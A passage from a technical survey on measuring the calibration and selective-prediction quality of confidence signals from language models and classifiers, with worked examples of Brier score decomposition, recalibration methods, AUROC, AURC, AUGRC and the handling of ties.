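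At each point on the confidence scale, smooth calibration error combines the errors (grade minus confidence) of all the answers, giving more weight to those nearby. It then adds up the absolute values of the results along the scale. Because there are no bin boundaries for answers to cross, small changes in confidence have small effects. With a smoothing width of 0.05, the slight change to signal A raises its error from 0 to only about 0.008. Signal B's error is still 0.355, because it is overconfident everywhere after smoothing.

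The smoothing width still has to be set, either by hand or automatically. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which uses smooth error to measure the calibration of language models, fixes the width at 0.05 to make the results comparable with ordinary ECE, although this slightly weakens the mathematical guarantees. Smoothing also doesn't solve the problem of constant signals. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of models that interpret pulse readings, points out that always predicting the average still looks well calibrated. And because smooth error is insensitive to small changes, it can miss ones that affect decisions. For example, a threshold of exactly 0.6 would let through only the wrong answers from the altered signal A. For this reason, Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure based on intervals that matter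 for decisions.

Plain ECE is still common in 2026, usually with one of these measures as a check. *ConfidenceBench* uses ten equal-width bins and puts smoothed diagrams in an appendix. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the same ten bins for its main results, then repeats the analysis with equal-mass bins and with smooth error, and gives bootstrap intervals for smooth error. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECE, smooth error, the Brier score and AUROC. The sweep is less common, but *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration results.

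Model developers often don't report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some. Most benchmarks already grade each answer, so to measure calibration developers would only need to record the model's confidence in each answer as well.

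### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins or smoothing. With a grade of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − grade)²

A lower score is better. Signal A's six right answers contribute 0.4² = 0.16 each and its four wrong ones 0.6² = 0.36 each, for a total of 2.40 and a score of 0.240. Signal B's right answers contribute less than 0.01 in total, but its four confident mistakes contribute 3.46, so its score is 0.347. Signal A therefore scores better than signal B, even though producing it requires knowing only the model's overall accuracy.

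The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model's confidence is p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7 and 0.25 for a confidence of 0.9. ECE provides no such incentive, since signal A already gets a perfect score with a constant confidence of 0.60.

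The first term penalizes miscalibration. The second is smallest when q is close to 0 or 1, so a signal also scores better if it separates answers that are almost certainly right from those almost certainly wrong. The Brier score therefore combines calibration with discrimination, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Splitting the score with isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues separate the two by calculating how well a signal would score if its numbers were corrected but kept in the same order. They correct the numbers with isotonic regression, which fits the grades as closely as possible without giving a higher confidence a lower corrected value.

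The usual algorithm is called pool-adjacent-violators. It starts with the grades in order of confidence, which for signal B, from 0.91 up to 1.00, are

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1

Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm pools the two and replaces both with their average. Here the only fall is from the answer at 0.95, which is right, to the one at 0.96, which is wrong, so both get 1/2. But the answer at 0.94 has a value of 1, which is higher than 1/2, so it joins the pool and all three get 2/3. No value is now higher than the one after it. The first four answers in the original table get 1, the next three get 2/3 and the last three get 0.

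Only the middle three still have any error. The two right answers contribute (1/3)² each and the wrong one (2/3)², so the Brier score is (1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9)/10 = 0.067. The split then takes three steps:

- **Miscalibration** is the original score minus the corrected score: 0.347 − 0.067 = 0.280.
- **Uncertainty** is the score from using the overall accuracy every time: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240.
- **Discrimination** is uncertainty minus the corrected score: 0.240 − 0.067 = 0.173.

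The Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty.

| Signal | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.173 | 0.240 |
| B, corrected | 0.067 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.240 |

Signal B scores worse than signal A entirely because of miscalibration. Miscalibration also explains why a leading European weather model scored poorly on the rain forecasts for Niamey. Its Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always giving the overall frequency of rain and the 0.234 from a simple reference forecast. The model had a higher discrimination term than the reference forecast (0.044 against 0.032), but its miscalibration term was three times as high.

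The corrected score of 0.067 makes signal B look better than it is because the correction was fitted to the same ten grades used to score it. Even confidences drawn at random would get a discrimination term above zero 89% of the time, because isotonic regression gives a flat line for only 23 of the 210 possible orders of six right and four wrong answers. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) accepts fitting on the test data for diagnosing a forecast, but says that corrected values meant for prediction must be tested on independent data. With thousands of answers, fitting and scoring on the same data inflates the apparent performance much less.

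A better Brier score does not necessarily show better calibration, because the score also depends on discrimination. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, agreement among samples had a higher ECE than stated confidence but a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). When the score was split using bins, agreement had a higher miscalibration term (0.008 against 0.002), but its better discrimination (0.064 against 0.032) outweighed this. A paper that reports an improved Brier score as evidence of better calibration should also report the miscalibration term.

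### How recalibration works

Recalibration learns a correction from one set of graded answers and applies it to new ones. The evaluator needs separate answers for fitting and testing, and both sets should come from the same kind of questions. Four methods are widely used.

**Histogram binning** sorts the answers used for fitting into bins by confidence and calculates the accuracy of each bin. Every new answer then gets the accuracy of its bin as its confidence. With ten equal-width bins, this would turn signal B into signal A, since all of B's answers share a bin. Narrower bins preserve more information but need more graded answers.

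**Isotonic regression** works as above, except that the evaluator applies the fitted steps to new answers. If the ten answers were the fitting set, a new answer with a confidence of 0.95 would get 2/3. Because the bins are also fitted, the method is flexible but can fit noise when there are few examples.

**Platt scaling** fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters. It takes the model's raw score z, from before the conversion to a probability, and calculates

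new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The evaluator chooses a and b to minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome). Stated confidence comes without a raw score, so the evaluator can use its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead. A stated confidence of 1 has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to cap it first, for example at 0.999.

**Temperature scaling** has only one parameter, T. It divides the model's raw scores for all the options by T before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If the scores for options A to D are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 0.83 without scaling and 0.58 with T = 2. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the model's answer stays the same. The evaluator again chooses the value with the lowest log loss, which takes a fraction of a second.

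*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that with only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with b = 0. Dividing the log-odds by T can move a confidence towards 0.5 but never past it, so signal B's wrong answer at 0.91 could not fall below 0.5. Platt scaling could bring it below 0.5 with a negative b.

Guo and colleagues compared these methods, apart from two-parameter Platt scaling, on image and text classifiers. These are some of their results, as ECE with 15 bins:

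| Model and data | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 2.66% | 4.99% | 1.26% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 6.48% | 2.35% | 2.02% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.28% | 4.52% | 5.18% | 1.99% |
| Text classifier, 20 Newsgroups | 8.02% | 3.60% | 5.52% | 4.11% |
| Text classifier, Reuters | 0.85% | 1.75% | 1.15% | 0.91% |

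Temperature scaling did best on most of the image tasks, even against more flexible methods that could have learned the same correction. One of those, matrix scaling, learns a separate weight for every pair of classes. On CIFAR-100 it fitted about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. The Reuters results show that recalibration can also slightly harm a model that is already well calibrated.

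However, these figures may understate the calibration error of temperature scaling. Temperature scaling produces a continuous range of confidences, so errors can cancel within each of the 15 bins, as Kumar and colleagues found on ImageNet. Histogram binning produces only a few distinct values, which makes its remaining error easier to measure. Kumar and colleagues combine the two methods by fitting a smooth curve, then replacing its values with their average in each bin. On CIFAR-10, with 100 bins, the combined method had 35% less calibration error than histogram binning.

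Histogram binning and isotonic regression are designed for yes-or-no outcomes, so tasks with many options need an extra step. The traditional solution is to fit a separate correction for each option, but with 1,000 ImageNet classes and 25,000 graded images, each correction has only about 25 positive examples. Correcting the options separately can also change which one ranks highest. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* instead uses all 25,000 images to fit a single correction for whether the model's answer was right. Free-text evaluation already has this yes-or-no form, since each answer comes with only a confidence and a grade.

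## Measuring discrimination and selective prediction

Recalibration corrects the values of a signal's confidences, but measures of discrimination and selective prediction use only the order of those confidences and the grades of the answers. These measures differ in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes and in whether a model also scores better for being right more often.

### AUROC

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

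AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

It is 22/24 = 0.917 for signal B and 0.5, the chance level, for signal A. Signal B ranks two pairs incorrectly because answer 5, which is wrong, has higher confidence than answers 6 and 7, which are right. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

With thousands of answers, using ranks is faster than comparing pairs. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence, starting at 1 for the lowest, and gives tied answers their average rank. Under signal B, the six right answers have ranks 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 4, which add up to 43. The smallest possible total for six answers is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, and the difference of 22 is the number of correctly ordered pairs. Under signal A, every answer has rank 5.5, so the total is 33 and the difference is 12,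 or half of the 24 pairs.

AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At each threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers that the system accepts against the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The area under the curve equals the probability calculated from the pairs. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own knowledge have long used a closely related measure, the gamma correlation. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the conversion as gamma = 2 × AUROC − 1, which holds when there are no ties. Signal B's gamma is 0.83.

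### Precision and recall when errors are rare

AUROC doesn't show how many right answers a reviewer would have to check to find the errors. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right. Of the right answers, 98 have lower confidence than any of the 20 wrong ones, and the other 882 have higher confidence than all of them. The AUROC is high, at 0.90, but a reviewer who starts with the least confident answers would check 98 right ones before finding the first error.

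The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this problem. Evaluators usually estimate it with average precision. They go through the answers from least to most confident and, at each error, calculate the share of answers so far that are wrong. Average precision is the mean of these shares, which is only 0.09 in the example. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the errors again came immediately after the least confident tenth of the right answers, AUROC would still be 0.90 but average precision would be 0.76.

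*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of AI for diagnosing a type of brain tumour, reports average precision beside AUROC for this reason. An uninformative signal has an average precision about equal to the error rate, so the 0.09 above is better than the 0.02 expected by chance. Because this baseline depends on the error rate, average precision is hard to compare between models with different accuracy.

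Under signal B, the errors are the first, second, third and sixth answers from the bottom. The shares are 1, 1, 1 and 4/6, with a mean of 0.917, which matches AUROC only by coincidence. The result also depends on whether the target is wrong or right answers. Treating right answers as the target and working down from the top gives 0.948, with a chance level of 0.6. AUROC is the same for either target. A paper that reports AUPRC should therefore give the error rate and state which target it uses.

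### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows what would happen if the system answered only the questions with the highest confidence. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, accepts them one at a time from the top and calculates the selective risk after each. For signal B, the steps are:

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10% to 40% | 0 | 0 |
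| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 0.400 |

The simplest way to use the curve is to read off one point. Signal B has a risk of 0.20 at 50% coverage, and its highest coverage with no errors is 40%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) notes that operators usually fix an error budget, such as 5%, and want the highest coverage within it, which is called coverage at fixed risk. The evaluator has to check the whole curve because risk doesn't always rise with coverage. With a budget of 15%, signal B is over the limit at 50% coverage but within it at 70%.

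The best point on a test set can perform worse in use, because the evaluator picked it after seeing the grades. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, measures risk and coverage on held-out data after choosing the threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates confidence in image classifiers, instead fixes the coverage and reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

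The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises every point in one number. The usual formula is the mean of the selective risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here R_k is the share of errors among the k most confident answers. A lower AURC is better. Signal B's ten risks add up to 1.493, so its AURC is 0.149. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

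A signal that ranks answers at random has the same expected risk at every coverage, so its AURC equals the error rate. Signal A's AURC is 0.40. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because full coverage includes the four errors. With all six right answers first, the risks are zero up to 60% coverage and then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, which gives an AURC of 0.113. Excess AURC (E-AURC) is AURC minus this minimum. Signal B's E-AURC is 0.037 and signal A's is 0.287.

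### When AUROC and AURC disagree

Two signals can have the same AUROC and very different AURCs. Suppose signals C and D rank the same ten answers, with R for right and W for wrong, as follows:

- Signal C: W R R R R R R W W W
- Signal D: R R R R W W R W W R

Signals C and D each put six of the 24 pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But the AURC is 0.358 for signal C and 0.204 for signal D. Signal C's most confident answer is wrong, so its risk is 100% at 10% coverage, 50% at 20% and 33% at 30%. These three points account for about half of its AURC.

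An error counts towards the selective risk once the system accepts it, and each risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted answers. An error in position k therefore adds (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)/N to AURC. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293, one in fifth place adds 0.085 and one in last place adds 0.010.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that equal AUROCs can hide different concentrations of high-confidence errors. These errors matter in malware detection because the system accepts them without sending them to an analyst. AURC ranks signal D above signal C, but D isn't always the better choice, because C makes fewer errors at 60% to 90% coverage. If the system will always answer at least half of the questions, the evaluator can average only the risks from 50% to 100%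 coverage. This partial AURC, which Galil and colleagues also describe, is 0.249 for signal C and 0.340 for signal D, which reverses the ranking.

### AUGRC

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that selective risk is suitable for describing one threshold but not for averaging over all thresholds. They propose generalised risk instead, which divides the number of errors among the questions the system answered by the total number of questions, including those it declined. If a system answers two of 1,000 questions and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 50% but its generalised risk is 0.1%.

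The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average of this risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For signal B, the generalised risk is 0 up to 40% coverage, 0.1 from 50% to 70%, and then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at 80%, 90% and 100%. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.10.

There is also an exact formula, which the following thought experiment explains. Suppose an evaluator draws two answers at random from a large test set with error rate e. The confidence of one becomes the threshold, and the other is the answer under test. Because any answer is equally likely to set the threshold, every coverage level is equally likely. AUGRC is therefore the probability that the tested answer is wrong and still gets through. This can happen in two ways:

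- Both answers are wrong, with probability e². The tested answer has the higher confidence half of the time, which gives e²/2.
- The tested answer is wrong and the threshold answer is right, with probability e(1 − e). The wrong answer gets through if its confidence is higher, which has probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives:

AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

For signal B, the error rate e is 0.4 and 1 − AUROC is 1/12, so AUGRC is 0.24/12 + 0.08 = 0.10. For signal A, AUGRC is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. The best possible AUGRC at this error rate is 0.08.

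Signals C and D both have an AUGRC of 0.14. When signals rank the same answers, the error rate is the same for all of them, so AUGRC always puts them in the same order as AUROC. AUGRC adds information only when accuracy differs or when grades aren't simply right or wrong. Both AUGRC and AURC can use partial grades. For example, the glioma study calculates AURC for tumour outlines, where the loss is 1 minus a score for how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one.

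### How much should a confident mistake count?

Suppose ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, and a wrong answer swaps places with a right answer just below it. AUGRC falls by 0.01 wherever the swap happens. AURC falls by 0.10 if the error moves from first place to second, but by only 0.011 if it moves from ninth to tenth. Traub and colleagues consider the extra weight AURC puts on high-confidence errors excessive, partly because a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking can get a better AURC.

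A ten-answer example shows how this can happen. Another model gets only five questions right, and its signal ranks its answers R R R W W R W W W R. This model is less accurate than the original model with signal C and, with an AUROC of 0.72, has worse discrimination. Yet its AURC is better, at 0.297 against 0.358. AUGRC ranks the original model as better, at 0.14 against 0.195.

Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, in which the method with better accuracy and discrimination had the worse AURC. That method was DeepGamblers, and the other based its confidence score on repeated runs of a classifier with parts of it randomly switched off. Four high-confidence errors, out of DeepGamblers' 446, caused the first four peaks in its risk curve. For both methods, the images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

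Grading errors are therefore a particular problem for AURC. If a grader wrongly marks answer 1 in the running example as incorrect, signal B's AURC rises from 0.149 to 0.442, while signal A's rises from 0.40 to 0.50. This shrinks signal B's lead over signal A by 77%, compared with 45% under AUGRC.

One argument for AURC's heavier weighting comes from Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), who use AURC's weights as rewards when training language models in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They argue that high-confidence answers deserve more attention because the system continues to accept them as the threshold rises. This is a good reason to penalise confident errors more, but AUGRC does that too. With ten answers, an error in the most confident answer adds 0.095 to AUGRC and one in the least confident adds 0.005. The argument doesn't show that the penalty should grow as steeply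 as it does in AURC.

The malware study has a more specific reason. It focuses on strict thresholds, where the system accepts few answers, and AUGRC gives this region little weight. Someone who receives one of those answers wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and it doesn't help them that the system declined 990 other questions, so selective risk is the right quantity for such uses. But AURC also treats every coverage level as equally likely, including 1%, and few systems would be worth running if they answered one question in a hundred. If the evaluator knows the likely range of coverage, a partial AURC for that range is more informative than either full area. Otherwise, AUGRC is the safer summary because a few disputed grades can't change it as much.

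The choice of metric affects published rankings, perhaps more at the top than at the bottom. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence methods on six image datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score moved from eighth place to third. In the malware study, however, AUGRC and E-AURC produced similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

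None of these measures accounts for how serious each error is, unless the grades do. Suppose answer 5 in the running example is a dangerous drug dose and answer 10 is a misspelt name. Swapping these two errors would make signal B much safer, because the dangerous answer would then have the lowest confidence. But the order of right and wrong answers would be the same, so AUROC, AURC and AUGRC wouldn't change. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC and shows that AURC can even be better for the system whose errors are more serious. It proposes an area that weights errors by how serious they are.

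### Accuracy and ranking in the same number

Suppose a model is 90% accurate and its signal has an AUROC of 0.70. Its AUGRC is 0.09 × 0.30 + 0.005 = 0.032, which is much better than signal B's 0.10, even though signal B ranks answers far more accurately. With a signal that ranks answers at random, the model would still score 0.05, which is better than the 0.08 a 60% accurate model would get with a perfect ranking.

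This is reasonable if the evaluator is choosing a whole system, since the more accurate model lets through fewer errors on average, but misleading if the goal is to find the better confidence method. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends AURC when the models differ, because AUROC ignores accuracy and can give an unfair picture of how the systems would perform. Galil and colleagues, who compared 523 image classifiers, instead preferred AUROC and coverage at a fixed accuracy, because an improvement in AURC could come from better ranking or just from higher accuracy.

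Galil and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models that predict stock prices. One is 95% accurate and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The other is 40% accurate, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so an investor who followed only the predictions at 0.6 would never make a mistake. The more accurate model has the better AURC (0.05 against about 0.23) and AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18), since lower is better for both. The less accurate model has the better AUROC (1 against 0.5). Galil and colleagues treat the less accurate model as superior, but which model is better depends on the investor. Someone who can tolerate a 5% error rate could use every prediction from the more accurate model, while the other offers only 40% as many usable predictions.

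Two of their ImageNet classifiers show the same conflict in real data. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet-V2-XL did not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM did at every coverage below 50%. The two models' risk-coverage curves cross, so neither model is better at every coverage.

**What E-AURC corrects.** E-AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which is above zero because the model's errors are eventually accepted. A perfect signal therefore scores zero whatever the model's accuracy, but a random signal's score depends on accuracy. In a large test of a model with error rate e, a perfect ranking has an AURC of e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) and a random signal has an AURC of e. The random signal's E-AURC is the difference, −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is 0.31 at 60% accuracy, 0.095 at 90% and 0.020 at 98%. A random signal on a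 model with 98% accuracy therefore gets a better (lower) E-AURC than signal B on the original model, which scored 0.037.

Subtracting the minimum from AUGRC has the same limitation. The remainder is e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC), which is 0.02 for signal B but 0.0098 for a worthless signal on the 98% accurate model. Dividing the remainder by e(1 − e) removes the effect of the error rate but leaves only 1 − AUROC.

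Cattelan and Silva (2023) divide the excess AURC by that of a random ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 at any accuracy. Signal B scores 0.13 and signal A scores 1. This solves the problem at both ends of the scale, but it keeps AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors, as Traub and colleagues point out. It is clearer to report accuracy and AUROC separately, alongside whichever area measure describes the system as a whole.

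When an evaluator compares several signals for the same set of answers, accuracy is constant, so the problem doesn't arise. But some confidence methods also change the answers, for example by retraining the model or asking it to reason first. A lower AURC or AUGRC alone then doesn't show that the confidence signal has improved.

### Ties and stated confidence

Language models use so few values when they state their confidence that many answers tie. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% more than half of the time.

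This limits the thresholds an operator can choose. When the system rejected 23.6% of Qwen's answers, the remaining answers were 97.9% accurate. To reach at least 98% accuracy, it had to reject 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

Ties also make the area under the curve depend on how the evaluator treats them. Suppose signal B gave its confidence only to the nearest 0.05. Answers 1 to 3 would have a confidence of 1.00, answers 4 to 8 would have 0.95, and answers 9 and 10 would have 0.90. The only thresholds would then give coverages of 30%, 80% and 100%, with risks of 0, 0.25 and 0.40. AURC could be any of the following:

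| Treatment of ties | AURC |
|---|---|
| Software happens to put right answers first | 0.113 |
| Straight lines between the three points | 0.128 |
| Average over all orders of the tied answers | 0.167 |
| Only the thresholds that exist | 0.205 |
| Software happens to put wrong answers first | 0.225 |

Putting the right answers first makes this coarse signal look like a perfect ranking. This can happen by accident if the data file lists the right answers first and the sorting program keeps tied answers in their original order.

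The other three treatments correspond to different ways of running the system. If it must accept or reject all answers with the same confidence together, it can reach only the coverages set by the existing thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend this treatment, which they call stepwise interpolation. If the system can choose at random among tied answers, it can reach any coverage, and its expected risk is the average over all orders of the tied answers. *ShiftGuard* uses this average. Straight lines between the points generally don't correspond to either policy, and here they make AURC look too good.

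The treatment of ties can reverse a ranking of methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five on four classification datasets, using the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. This is the same idea as AURC, except that a higher value is better:

| Method | Straight lines | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
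| Stated confidence, with two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Mean stated confidence of several samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. With only four samples, many answers can tie at full agreement. By convention, the curve reaches an accuracy of 100% when the system rejects everything. Suppose 70% of answers have full agreement and 80% of those are right. A straight line from 100% accuracy when the system accepts nothing to 80% when it accepts those answers averages 90%, although the method can't do better than 80% anywhere in that range. Token probabilities take many different values, so the method of interpolation hardly affects their score.

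AUROC and AUGRC handle ties more naturally. AUROC counts each tied pair as half, so the rounded version of signal B gets 21/24 = 0.875. Its AUGRC is 0.11, whether the evaluator uses the formula or draws straight lines between the three points. Straight lines are correct if the system accepts tied answers at random, because the expected number of accepted errors then rises at a constant rate. They still make the signal look better than it is if the system must accept or reject all the tied answers together.

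Papers don't always explain how they handled ties. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which tries to reproduce an earlier result, compares two signals based on how a model's uncertainty changes during its reasoning: a yes-or-no flag for whether the change is always in the same direction, and a count of the exceptions. The original paper reported an AURC of 0.311 for both. The flag only separates 221 of 300 reasoning chains from the other 79, whereas the count also ranks those 79. The two signals would generally have different areas under the full risk-coverage curve, so the reproduction suggests that the original calculation may have stopped at 73.7% coverage. The reproduction calculated the area both ways and averaged over 50 random orders of the tied answers.

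A better solution is a finer signal. Merdjanovska and colleagues average all the digits the model might have written in each position, weighted by probability, instead of using only the stated "95". On SST-2, this increased the number of different confidence values from eight to 630, and the system reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, it raised the stepwise area from 0.713 to 0.736. The method needs access to token probabilities. Averaging the stated confidence of several samples did almost as well without them but cost about four times as much.

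### Estimating the areas from a limited test

Even without ties, different formulas give different values of AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points on the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range, from 1/N to 1. For signal B, this gives 0.144 instead of 0.149. Without the division, it would give 0.129. These differences shrink as the test grows, but they matter in small studies.

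The same paper warns against pooling answers from separately calibrated models. It divides its data into five folds and scales the confidences in each with a different temperature. Calculating AURC on the pooled answers can give a noticeably different result from averaging the five folds' AURCs, because a confidence of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in every fold.

AUGRC has a similar choice of formulas. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, joins the points with straight lines and warns that averaging the generalised risks at the N coverage levels instead adds e/(2N), where e is the error rate. For signal B, averaging would give 0.12 instead of 0.10. The difference is the same for every signal on the same answers, but it can change a comparison between models with different error rates.

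**Sampling error in AURC.** Researchers usually want to know what AURC would be for all the questions a system might receive, and a test set only provides an estimate. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC on an unlimited number of questions is a weighted error rate. If G is the share of answers with confidence no higher than a given answer's, the weight of an error there is

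−ln(1 − G)

The weight is 0.69 at the median, 2.3 where the top 10% begins and 4.6 where the top 1% begins. It has no upper limit, although the average over all answers is 1.

In a test of N answers, the usual formula for AURC replaces this weight with 1/k + … + 1/N, where k is the answer's position from the top. Zhou and colleagues prove that this estimate is biased in general but approaches the true AURC as the test grows. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln N / N), slightly slower than the usual 1/√N. They also study an alternative weight, −ln(1 − r/(N + 1)), where r is the answer's rank from the bottom. For signal B, this alternative gives an AURC of 0.140 instead of 0.149. On image and text datasets, both estimates approached the full-test value as the sample size grew from 8 to 1,024.

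The weights are least certain for the most confident answers, which also have the largest weights. With 1,000 answers, the typical error in the weight is about 0.03 at the median but 0.3 at the cutoff for the top 1%. A single unlucky error among the most confident answers can therefore change AURC substantially. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.0013. An error at the very top would add 0.0075 to AURC, almost six times that amount, but only 0.001 to AUGRC. Bootstrap intervals are especially useful for AURC because they show how much it depends on a few highly confident answers.

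Zhou and colleagues also tested SELE, a simpler approximation that weights each error by r/N. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proposed it because it is easier to use in training. SELE tended to underestimate AURC, twice SELE tended to overestimate it, and neither reliably improved with more data. This is because SELE is the average of the generalised risks, which equals AUGRC plus e/(2N). It is therefore a poor estimate of AURC but a good estimate of AUGRC when the test set is large. For signal B, SELE is 0.12.

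**How many answers to grade.** To compare two models' accuracy, an evaluator only needs to grade the questions on which their answers differ, because a shared answer adds the same amount to both scores. Kuboyama shows that this isn't enough for comparing selective prediction. Suppose two models give the same answers to two questions, but each is more confident in a different answer. If only one answer is wrong, the model that is less confident in it is better at selective prediction, and the evaluator can't tell which model that is without grading.

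In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, grading the answers on which the models disagreed was always enough to tell which model was more accurate, but never enough to tell which had the lower AUGRC. To determine the latter, even an evaluator who knew in hindsight which answers to grade would have had to grade 56% to 57% of them on average. Kuboyama also compared confidence scores for pretrained image classifiers on sets of 10,000 images. Finding the score with the lowest AUGRC required 68% to 91% of the grades, and finding one with an AUGRC within 0.0005 of the lowest still required 50% to 67%.

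## Whether better calibration brings better selective prediction

Most recalibration methods don't improve selective prediction, even though calibration and selective prediction both depend on how confidence relates to correctness. These methods usually apply a strictly increasing function to the confidences, which preserves their order. For every old threshold, there is therefore an adjusted one at which the system accepts the same set of answers. AUROC, AURC and AUGRC depend only on these sets and the grades, so they stay the same, while ECE can take almost any value.

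Here are four adjustments to signal B, with ECE calculated over ten equal-width bins:

| Adjustment | Confidence afterwards | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.355 | 0.917 | 0.149 |
| Multiply by 0.4 and add 0.2 | 0.564 to 0.600 | 0.018 | 0.917 | 0.149 |
| Subtract 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.545 | 0.917 | 0.149 |
| Isotonic regression | 0, 2/3 or 1 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.130 |
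| Histogram binning | always 0.60 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

The first two adjustments are strictly increasing, so neither changes the ranking, even though one almost eliminates the calibration error and the other makes it much worse. The operator has to reset the threshold to match the new confidences, because a system that kept a threshold of 0.95 would answer nothing after either adjustment.

### When recalibration changes the order

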